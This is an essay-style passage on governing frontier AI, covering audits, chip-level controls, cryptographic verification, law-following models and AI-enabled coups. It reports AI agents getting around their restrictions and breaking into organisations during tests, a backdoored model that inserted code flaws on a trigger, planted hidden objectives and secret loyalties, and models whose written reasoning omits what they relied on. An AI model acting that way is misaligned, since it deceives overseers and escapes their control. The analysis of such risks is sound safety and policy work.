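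The scores measure disclosure, so they may be a poor guide to behaviour. A company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, and companies have some reason to keep their security arrangements private. A company could also describe a good procedure and then ignore it. Some of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any released by mid-2023, which several of the 16 companies may never have built.

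These problems limit what readers can conclude from the study about any one company. But two years after the first promises, even researchers who looked carefully couldn't tell whether companies had kept many of them.

### Companies that did stop

In 2026 some developers did hold back, to their own disadvantage. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

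OpenAI went further in late September, pausing training of its latest models after more of its agents had got around their restrictions. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

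These cases count against the view that companies will never put safety ahead of a launch. They also weaken the claim that no developer can realistically stop alone, though a few weeks' delay is much easier to bear than the year or more that a hard safety problem might need.

But the companies stopped after something had already gone wrong, with customers, journalists and politicians watching. A company in that position may lose more by carrying on than by stopping. The 2023 pledge was supposed to apply earlier, when tests showed warning signs that nobody outside the company knew about. The companies also decided for themselves how long to stop and what was safe enough to restart.

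### Who chooses the checker

The value of an outside check depends on who appoints and pays the checker, who sees the findings, and what happens if they are bad.

The best evidence on the first two comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment that changed the rules for a random group of these factories. Auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Later, they were also paid for accuracy. Under the old rules, auditors often reported that factories were just inside the legal limit when they were well over it. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

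The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than judging the risks of an AI model. That should make the problem worse for AI, because an auditor who wants to please a client has more room to do so when the right answer is uncertain.

Anthropic chooses its own outside reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval. Reviewers may not hold a financial interest in the company or get all their revenue from Anthropic and similar companies, though they may get much of it that way. They publish their findings and may criticise Anthropic as long as they keep its secrets. But a review is compulsory only when the company's models pass the threshold for automating AI research and the published risk report leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for one. A bad review doesn't block anything, but Anthropic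 hopes the public and employees will take it seriously.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed checking AI companies more closely by embedding outside evaluators in them. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic won't slow development, which the essay also proposes, unless the whole industry does.

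Evaluators inside a company could see models long before release and notice when staff skipped a test. But evaluators who share an office with the staff they are checking may adopt their views. A voluntary pledge also leaves a company free to choose evaluators it likes and to end their access, unless a contract or law prevents this.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles these problems better. It has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. The commission employs them and reassigns them after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. Industry fees cover most of the commission's costs, but a plant can't pick its inspector or refuse to pay because it disliked a report. The commission publishes inspection findings and can shut a plant down.

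The voluntary accord that six companies signed with Trump is closer to the old rules in Gujarat, because each company hires its own auditor and faces no legal penalty for failing an audit. Officials could use their other powers against a company that failed, but they could also ignore the failures of a company they liked. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed all its internal controls even if those controls were too weak. The yearly outside review that Anthropic promises in its policy has the same limit, since it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

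California has made companies' promises partly enforceable. A 2025 law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and may not make materially false statements about whether they are following the framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company valued at hundreds of billions. As passed, the law required companies to describe how they use outside assessors but didn't require an independent audit.

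Employees may be the best source of information for enforcing the law, since they can see what a company really does. SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety if they report a catastrophic danger. OpenAI's exit agreements had shown why they might need protection. Until May 2024, the company told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they agreed in writing never to criticise it.

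The law treats a company's framework much as Anthropic treated its pledge to pause. The company must follow the framework while it is in force, but can rewrite it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework to meet the law's requirement, so the state would enforce that document rather than the Responsible Scaling Policy.

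## Limits built into chips, cryptography and models

An AI company can rewrite its own safety framework, and a legislature can rewrite the law that makes the company follow it. Some engineers want to build limits into the machines instead, so that nobody can break them just by changing their mind. A chip that can't run without permission is closer than a constitution to the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. But somebody still decides what the chip permits and holds the keys that can change those permissions.

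### Chips that report where they are

American export controls restrict where companies can sell advanced AI chips, but smugglers route them through other countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check a chip's location using servers in known places. A modern AI chip holds a secret key that it can use to prove its identity. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server times the reply.

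Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. If the answer arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server and can't be in Shenzhen. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but making it seem closer would require extracting its key and using it in a device near the server.

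Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms. The software version of this check needs more engineering but no fundamental research. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

### Rules that several governments must agree to change

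Chips could also enforce rules about how people use them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a design that would work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which sees the data and instructions going in and out.
2. The second processor checks the chip's work against a set of rules, such as a limit on the total computation used to train a model, and blocks anything that breaks them.
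3. If someone tampers with the case, the device erases its secret keys. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.
4. The processor accepts new rules only if enough of the designated key holders have signed them.
5. Each set of rules expires, perhaps after three months. The chip then stops working until its owner installs a new set, so owners can't ignore a change.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that major states or groups of states each hold a private key. The manufacturer would put the matching public keys into every processor during assembly. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe how a processor would check an update. It would ignore signatures from anyone not on its list and count each signer only once. It would then check the remaining signatures against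 the public keys and accept the update once it found the required number of valid ones.

Requiring more key holders to sign a rule makes abuse harder but obstruction easier. Suppose five governments hold keys and four must sign to impose a rule. Three governments can't impose one, but any two can block it. If all five must sign, a single government can block a rule that the others consider urgent. With five key holders, the number needed to impose a rule and the number needed to block one always add up to six.

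A quorum prevents one government from rewriting the rules for its own benefit or abandoning them suddenly, although a government that can make its own chips could still leave gradually by making chips without them. But a quorum can't prevent collusion. Four of five governments could sign a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by the fifth. They could also use an update to remove the fifth from the list of governments that approve future updates. Designers could make the list impossible to update, but then nobody could correct a mistake in it.

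The quorum also gives people much less protection from governments than it gives governments from each other. If all five governments wanted to stop dissidents from running an uncensored model, they could easily agree on a rule to do so. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a global system has "significant potential for abuse". One of their remedies is a permanent minimum set of rights that would let small groups of chips run anything, whatever the governments signed. But if this exception had a security flaw, nobody could force owners to install a fix.

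Hardware can't enforce every purpose either. A chip may be able to detect that a model is searching software for security holes, but not whether the owner means to repair or exploit them. Like courts, chips can enforce a numerical limit much more easily than a purpose.

Enforced rules could make an agreement less stable. If one government secretly found a way around them, its rivals' chips would still be restricted. *International Security Applications* therefore argues that an agreement based only on checking compliance might last longer, because the other side could respond as soon as it detected cheating.

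In a simplified version of its calculation, the present balance of power is worth 1 to each of two states, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a state that cheats first has a 75 percent chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.125 before allowing for the risk of catastrophe. The state should then keep the agreement if it thinks a race carries more than an 11 percent risk of catastrophe. If rivals respond so slowly that cheating gives it a 90 percent chance of winning, that threshold rises to 26 percent.

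None of this is close to widespread use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would replace the older chips in frontier development roughly four to eight years after a manufacturer began work on the new ones. Ansari found no prototype of a system that lets several governments jointly approve a training run.

### Proving a claim without handing over the data

Cryptography could limit what an overseer learns. If the EU's AI Office could confirm that a model had passed a safety test without seeing how the model worked, the office would have fewer secrets to pass to European competitors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a monitoring body that would have access only to the information it needs for verification.

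A developer can start by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, a short string of characters computed from the model's weights. In practice, nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint or find different weights that produce the same one, so the developer can't secretly substitute another model later.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about a model is true without revealing anything else about the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines such proofs with cryptographic commitments. An auditor first decides what to measure, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. The developer then commits to the model's weights. The auditor chooses the test questions only after that, so the developer can't train the model to answer them. The developer runs the test and sends the score with a proof that the committed model achieved it.

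Generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These times cover only the main operations, with test sequences of 512 tokens (word fragments), so a complete audit of a frontier model would take much longer. The proof can't show that the model will behave as well on other questions, or that the company's customers are using the same model.

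Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

Secure hardware is faster. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that hides its work even from the computer's owner and can sign a report of which program it ran. Researchers have used one to test a model while hiding the model from the tester and the test questions from the developer. But attackers have repeatedly broken earlier versions, for example by measuring a processor's timing or power use.

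Frontier training also uses thousands of chips, which would have to combine their records without counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If A simply added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would report 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip keep a separate count for every other chip whose work contributed to the result. They calculate that a list covering a million sources would need only about 30 megabytes.

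The table combines Ansari's ratings with the results from Liang and colleagues.

| What an overseer wants to know | Method | State of the method in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is in a data centre | Inspectors visit | Usable now, but needs many staff |
| Roughly where a chip is | Timed replies | Software version needs only engineering |
| What one chip ran | Secure hardware | Exists, but needs research to withstand determined attackers |
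| How a finished model scores on a test | Fingerprint and zero-knowledge proof | Main operations timed for models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| How a developer trained a frontier model | Secure hardware or samples of training records | Needs research |
| The same | Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Impractical |

For now, an overseer who wants to know how a company trained a frontier model has to rely on people with access to the company's records, and on rules about what those people may do with the records.

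### Models that refuse unlawful orders

A third proposal puts the limit in the AI model itself. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and others argue that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that their argument starts from the law on human agents. An employee has to obey the law whatever his employer tells him, which makes it harder for employers to profit from crimes that others commit for them.

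A developer could train a model on a mixture of lawful and unlawful orders, reward it for refusing the unlawful ones, and then test it with illegal orders disguised as routine work. If an official told such a model to search a foreign intelligence database for people who had donated to the opposition, the model should work out the purpose of the search, recognise that the law forbids it, and refuse, however senior the official.

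But many disputes about government power are over what the law allows. In 2025 a model collecting tariffs for the US customs service would have had to decide whether Trump's emergency tariffs were lawful, a question that later divided the Supreme Court. A model that refused every order it doubted would block many lawful policies, but deferring to the government's lawyers would offer little protection from the government. In 2002, for example, Justice Department lawyers advised that waterboarding prisoners was legal, advice the department later withdrew.

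One compromise is for the model to refuse only plainly illegal orders and follow court rulings on everything else. This would stop some serious abuses, but function creep usually happens where the law is unclear or out of date. A law-following model could still help an agency profile people from location records the agency had bought legally. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. Many laws also depend on intent, and it is unclear how to apply that to a model.

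Until a court rules, the developer who trains the model largely decides which interpretation of the law it follows. Officials may resent this as a veto held by a company, and under the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Claude, they might treat the trained refusals as "manipulation". Anyone who controls the model's weights can try to train the refusals away, or use similar methods to make the model loyal to one leader.

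### The wiretap law and Salt Typhoon

The main objection to all these mechanisms is that, once built for a narrow purpose, they can be used for a wider one. Telephone wiretaps are the best-known case. By the early 1990s, the FBI feared that digital networks would make calls harder to intercept. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 therefore required phone companies to build their networks so that police with legal authority could listen in. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission extended the requirement to broadband providers and many internet phone services.

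In 2024 the United States discovered that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of its phone companies. According to eSecurity Planet's *FCC Drops Telecom Cyber Rules Despite China Espionage Warnings*, they targeted both the networks and the systems that carriers must maintain for lawful interception. American officials said the hackers had copied some information subject to court-ordered requests, which could tell China which of its spies the United States was watching. The Record's *FCC spikes Biden-era cyber regulations prompted by Salt Typhoon telecom breaches* (2025) reports that the hackers also stole correspondence belonging to Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 election campaign.

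The wiretap law required phone companies to maintain systems that were especially valuable to a foreign spy, but it was at most partly to blame for the intrusion. The hackers exploited ordinary security flaws and took many call records that the companies would have kept anyway. A clearer example is Greece, where intruders in 2004 and 2005 secretly used interception software built into Vodafone's telephone exchanges to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

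In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the 1994 law also required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling in November by two votes to one. According to TechSpot, the chairman argued that Congress had meant to guarantee that police could intercept calls, not to regulate the security of entire networks. Commissioner Gomez dissented, saying the hack had shown how few incentives companies have to fix the flaws that allowed it (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025). Carriers must still make interception possible.

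### The dispute over tracking AI chips

In May 2025 members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require manufacturers to verify the location of advanced AI chips they export. Manufacturers would also have to tell the government if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with its location check. The chip company Nvidia said its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether location features could give Americans access to secure systems, which Nvidia denied.

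The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the mechanisms the bill would require could make chips easier to hack. It also points out that the bill would have officials study whether to add mechanisms that check what a chip is doing, slow it down or switch it off.

Supporters reply that the location check reveals very little. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues in *The Chip Security Act* that the check protects privacy and needs no backdoor. Petrie and colleagues describe an even more private version, in which the chip times the signals itself and reports only that it is in a permitted area. The Fund adds that location checks would let the United States approve more exports, because officials could catch smugglers without restricting honest buyers.

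Under the clause the group quotes, the bill doesn't require kill switches. The group overstates this when it says the bill forbids them. A manufacturer could still add one, and a later law could require one.

A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. The semiconductor industry's trade association had called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia didn't confirm this account. Later in 2026, the company said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its tool to verify their chips'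 locations for government audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027, which would require each advanced chip to verify that it had a licence before it could connect. This would give the licence issuer much more power than a location check does. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that chips should work only if they can prove their location. The proposal is part of a plan to preserve governments' ability to restrain AI development, a much wider aim than catching smugglers.

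These proposals are public, so legislators can accept location checks without accepting licences. But the technical step between the two may be small. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might be enough to make existing chips require regular permission to run. Chips with the usual protection accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so a government with authority over that company could try to make it sign such an update. A legal ban on adding the requirement would help, and so would letting outsiders inspect the code. A chip that can't accept the change would provide stronger protection, but its owner couldn't fix some security flaws.

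### When commitment makes threats believable

A device that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. Suppose two governments must both sign a new set of chip rules every three months, or all their AI chips will stop. Government A threatens not to sign unless government B makes a concession that would lose B 5. If A doesn't sign, the shutdown will lose A 4 and B 10. B can refuse the concession, because A will still be better off signing when the deadline comes.

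Now suppose A locks its signing key in a tamper-proof processor that will sign only after B has made the concession. A can no longer back down, so B must choose between losing 5 and losing 10, and it gives in. If B has already locked itself into refusing, both countries' chips stop. A government could threaten its own citizens in the same way, by programming chips to cut off any city where people held a banned protest. Officials might then be unable to show mercy, even if they later wanted to.

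*International Security Applications* recognises that key holders could hold the system "hostage" by refusing to sign. It suggests letting a majority extend the existing rules when not everyone agrees on new ones. With three key holders, though, two could still threaten the third. If one signature were enough, a government could secretly keep the old rules running in its own data centres after agreeing to stricter ones.

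When the rules expire, chips could fall back on a limited set of permitted uses instead of shutting down. If this reduced B's loss from 10 to 3, B would do better to refuse A's demand, even if A had no way to back down.

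## What changes when officials and soldiers can be replaced by AI

A government that programs chips to cut off a city doesn't need anyone to obey the order. Until now, rulers have needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people have refused. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals alarmed Congress and the public, and Nixon left office within ten months.

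AI is already reducing the number of people a government needs. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) says that 20 people using Project Maven, a US military programme that analyses video with AI, can do work that once took 2,000. Suppose the work served an illegal purpose, and each person had a 1 percent chance of refusing or telling a journalist, whatever the others did. With 2,000 people, the chance that everyone would comply and stay silent is about two in a billion. With 20, it is 82 percent. Real people influence each other, as the merchants and farmers did in the earlier example, so these figures are only illustrative. But they suggest that AI could weaken this limit on rulers long before it replaces everyone.

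Replacing the last 20 people with copies of one AI model would weaken this check on a ruler further, because copies tend to respond alike. The ruler could also test an order on a private copy beforehand and reword it until the model complied, whereas asking a general whether he would support a coup is dangerous because he may report the conversation. But if developers trained the model to refuse unlawful orders and the training held, every copy would refuse.

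### Coups without human supporters

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how one person or a small group might use AI to seize a country in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They consider AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They say this is far beyond the AI of April 2025, when they published the report. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

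One danger is AI that openly obeys the head of an institution. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots trained to follow both the law and the president, and nobody specifies what they should do when the two conflict. The president has a legitimate claim to command the army, so his request for obedient robots would sound reasonable, especially during a war. Davidson and colleagues add that it would be hard to judge his orders in a constitutional crisis, when courts and officials disagree about what the law requires.

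AI could also be secretly loyal to one person, reliably advancing that person's interests while appearing to serve everyone. The head of an AI company could replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him, then order those systems to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation. That generation would help design the one after it. By the time an army bought robots from the company, the AI systems checking them for secret loyalties might have the same loyalty.

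Parts of this are already possible. In an experiment published in 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. But nobody has demonstrated a model that flexibly pursues someone's interests for years without being discovered, which is much more complex than a fixed response to a trigger.

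Auditors have had some success too. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which researchers planted a hidden objective in a model. Teams that could examine the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model didn't. An audit's success may therefore depend on how much the company lets the auditors see.

The third danger is that a few people have AI far more capable than anyone else's. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI could do all the research needed to improve AI, a head start of a few months might become a huge lead. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would then produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months, though this situation has never occurred. The report also predicts that rising costs will reduce the number of leading developers, although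 it acknowledges that the number near the frontier had grown. A dataset of the most expensive models to train includes only four groups between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty after that.

The table shows four ways these dangers could lead to a military coup, with one of the report's proposed safeguards for each.

| Route to a coup | What it requires | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI obeys one leader | Robots or drones have replaced many soldiers | No one person can command enough of them to stage a coup |
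| Military AI is secretly loyal to someone | The same, and auditors have missed the loyalty | Armies use AI from several independent developers |
| Someone hacks military AI | The same, and the attacker has much better hacking AI than the defenders | Defenders use the best hacking AI first, to find and fix weaknesses |
| Someone secretly builds a private army | AI can design weapons and run factories with almost no human help | Several government bodies oversee weapons development |

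A coup might need only part of an army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with very few soldiers. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. These small groups won because other forces didn't intervene. Coups are rare in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The historical cases therefore show that a small force can be enough where people are ready to accept a new ruler. We can only guess whether robots could take over a country where most people would resist.

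### Safeguards that a leader could remove

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Because the most dangerous person may run the company, they also want security measures that restrict even its senior executives. Different teams would control different stages of training, several people would review all the code, and independent auditors would see the training data. AI systems would alert outsiders if anyone asked for help with a coup.

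They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but give reasons the safeguards could still work. Many leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Removing a safeguard could also harm other powerful people, who would resist. And changing some safeguards takes two parties. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested that last reason in 2026. Officials couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, but they could exclude the company and reach an agreement with OpenAI. Buying from several developers protects an army against one developer's secret loyalties. But it also lets the government avoid a developer whose terms it dislikes, so a contractual limit isn't much use unless it covers the whole industry.

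### A president who could supervise everyone

A president could also gain power from AI without breaking the law. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, describes how in a lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI. He argues that presidents have had weak control over the nearly three million federal employees mainly for practical reasons. One person can't know what they are all doing, and employees can delay or quietly ignore instructions.

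Rozenshtein gives a real example of this change. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump had set up to cut spending, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email inviting them to resign. It later asked them to list what they had done that week, and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. The same technology could search all their messages for signs of dissent.

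He then imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts. Officials would use it to check every memo against the president's wishes. A president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues closely, but the model could also predict his view on wetlands permits or the labelling of organic food. This part is a projection, and predicting what someone would decide about a matter he has never considered is much harder than sorting emails. Where the model guessed wrong, officials would in effect be obeying whoever trained it.

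In the delegation model, such a system would replace every agency's biases with the president's. This would help Congress only when the president wanted what Congress had intended. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission made the problem worse, because a president who can dismiss commissioners only needs to find out which ones are resisting him.

AI could also change the effect of existing laws. Suppose a law sets a fine of $500, and inspectors catch one offence in a hundred. An offender pays $5 per offence on average. If AI caught every offence, the average would rise to $500 without a vote in Congress. Rozenshtein points out that legislators often set harsh penalties because they expect officials to ignore minor cases. He accepts that catching everyone might be fairer than catching a few. The greater danger may be a government that detects every offence but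 chooses whom to charge. Most people have broken some rule, so such a government could easily prosecute an opponent.

The lecture describes three other ways for presidents to gain power:

- AI-enabled attacks on power grids or banks could make emergencies almost constant, and courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies.
- A government could send every citizen different persuasive messages, because the First Amendment doesn't limit the government's own speech.
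- Secret military AI could finish an operation before Congress heard of it, and nobody might be able to explain the system's decision afterwards.

Rozenshtein says all this is possible with existing tools or will be within a few years, but most of his examples are imagined. He used Trump's emergency tariffs to illustrate the growth of emergency powers, but the Supreme Court ruled against those tariffs four months after the lecture, which shows that courts don't always defer.

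His remedies include limiting emergencies to 30 or 60 days unless someone renews them, and giving Congress and the courts more technical experts. He concedes that a president could veto new limits. He also asks whether the delays and disagreements that make a bureaucracy frustrating might protect people from tyranny. They also protect bad habits, such as the FBI's careless searches for Americans' messages, so keeping all of them would have drawbacks.

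### States that no longer need their citizens

Even without a coup or an ambitious president, governments could gradually stop serving people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. States need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices.
2. This gives even selfish rulers a reason to educate people, keep them fairly content and sometimes grant them rights.
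3. AI could take over most of this work, and governments could tax its profits instead of people's wages.
4. Rulers would then lose much of their reason to care what people want.
5. AI would also make surveillance and policing more effective, so people would find it harder to resist.

Nobody has to plan this outcome. A government that kept human soldiers and officials while its rivals automated might fall behind, so each government would have a reason to automate even if all of them disliked the result. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and even to tell them what the law was.

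Historical evidence supports the claim that dependence matters. Kulveit and colleagues cite research linking the growth of representative government to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. They also point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These governments can operate with less public support and use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

But the evidence from oil is disputed. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil wealth to make them less democratic. Institutions that predate oil wealth may therefore survive it.

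The treatment of pensioners raises a similar doubt. Most of them no longer work or fight, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. If votes are enough to protect people, automation needn't ruin everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers, whom the state still needs and who expect to grow old themselves. We can't settle the matter from history, because nobody has seen elections operate for long in a country that needs almost none of its people.

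The economic steps are projections too. Workers have received about 60 percent of US national income for more than a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues think AI will be different because it could do nearly all mental work, leaving people no better jobs to move into. If they are right, laws giving people a share of AI profits would help them stay wealthy, but they would still depend on a government that could change those laws. Republican theorists would call that dependence domination.

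### One government project or several companies

Some Americans have proposed that the government combine the most advanced AI research in a single project, as it did with nuclear weapons in the 1940s. This could improve security and remove the pressure to race, which Anthropic gave as its main reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Davidson and colleagues accept these benefits but think a single project would make a coup more likely. Outside groups might all lack the skill to find a secret loyalty in its models. The government and army would depend on one supplier, and the project would have no competitors pushing it to share its best AI.

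Invented numbers can illustrate when five AI projects would carry less risk of a coup than one. Suppose each project has a 2 percent chance of having a leader who tries to seize power. If there is only one project and its leader would succeed half the time, the chance of a successful coup is 1 percent. If there are five projects, and rivals with similar AI reduce each leader's chance of success to 5 percent, the total is about 0.5 percent. At 10 percent, the total is about 1 percent, the same as for one project. Five projects are therefore safer only if competition makes each attempt less than a fifth as likely to succeed. The calculation leaves out accidents caused by racing, which could outweigh the difference.

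Bullock, Hammond and Krier, in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), warn that advanced AI could make the state too strong or too weak. A single AI project gives the state enormous power over its citizens. If several companies have AI that the state lacks, the state may be unable to protect citizens from them. Davidson's scenarios include both problems. One villain is a president with his own AI workforce, and another is a company head whose factories build drones faster than the government can take legal action against him.

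*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make a single AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether to create one. Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, and also whenever the effective computing power used for training grew by a set amount or a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Both staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. A board of experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve training new models and expanding what models were allowed to do.

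She also wants urgent warnings to reach the top quickly. Her precedent is CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She would give staff with safety concerns a protected way to dissent, with a representative who could argue for them anonymously.

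Most of these features help honest leaders discover a danger in time but do less to restrain leaders who are the danger, although Hastings-Woodhouse calls for plans to deal with a power grab inside the project. Her board might be the strongest check, but under the Supreme Court's recent ruling the president could probably dismiss its members at will. Congress might have to approve major decisions itself. Davidson and colleagues suggest this for especially serious decisions, along with oversight by courts and allied countries.

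They also propose a compromise in which one project trains the models and several organisations adapt and sell them. This would stop one organisation from controlling everyone's access. But if the original model had a secret loyalty, every adapted version might inherit it, so independently trained models give better protection. Sharing everything with everyone would go too far, because it would arm the one person in 10 million whom Bostrom worries about.

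### Overseers who rely on AI themselves

Overseers may have to use AI to keep up with the systems they inspect. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in administrative law, the rules legislatures and courts use to control agencies that know more than they do. An AI system that advises a regulator creates the same problem as the agency in the delegation model, because it may know the best test length but have different aims from the regulator.

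Caputo argues that a legislature should delegate for a specific purpose and may need to keep some decisions for people, such as how the military uses autonomous AI. Agencies must consider the evidence, give their true reasons and answer public comments, and Caputo suggests that overseers could require the same of AI. But Caputo also argues that legislators shouldn't refuse all expert help, because they would lose the benefits of delegation.

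One of his examples is deciding when a company must carry out a full assessment of a model's risks. An AI with clear instructions could study the evidence and propose a threshold, and an accountable person would decide whether to accept it. This is sensible if the person can judge the proposal. But if that person approves hundreds of proposals a week, the AI is really making the decisions and the person only takes the blame when they go wrong.

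Caputo's requirement of true reasons may be the hardest to meet. He hopes researchers will learn to check a model's reasons more thoroughly than anyone can check an official's, by examining its internal workings and its written reasoning. But *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, found that models often used a hint to answer a question without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so a regulator that read only that reasoning could be misled.

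Rost's (2026) deeper objection, in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, is that theories about controlling authority assume that the people in charge and the people they govern can understand roughly the same things. The paper's main case is a superintelligent system that governs within legal limits. Some of its reasoning might be hidden only because people lack the tools to inspect it, but some might be beyond human understanding even if people could inspect all of it.

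Rost argues that several checks would then fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and choose someone else next time. If people couldn't understand the AI system at all, they couldn't judge its explanations, tell whether it had done well or know which decisions to challenge. All of these seemingly independent checks depend on people's ability to evaluate what the authority does.

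Some limits require much less understanding. A legislature can cap the length of a safety test or end a system's authority on a fixed date without following the system's reasoning. Weaker overseers can also partly supervise stronger AI, as Rost acknowledges. People can often check an answer they couldn't have found themselves, such as a computer's solution to an equation.

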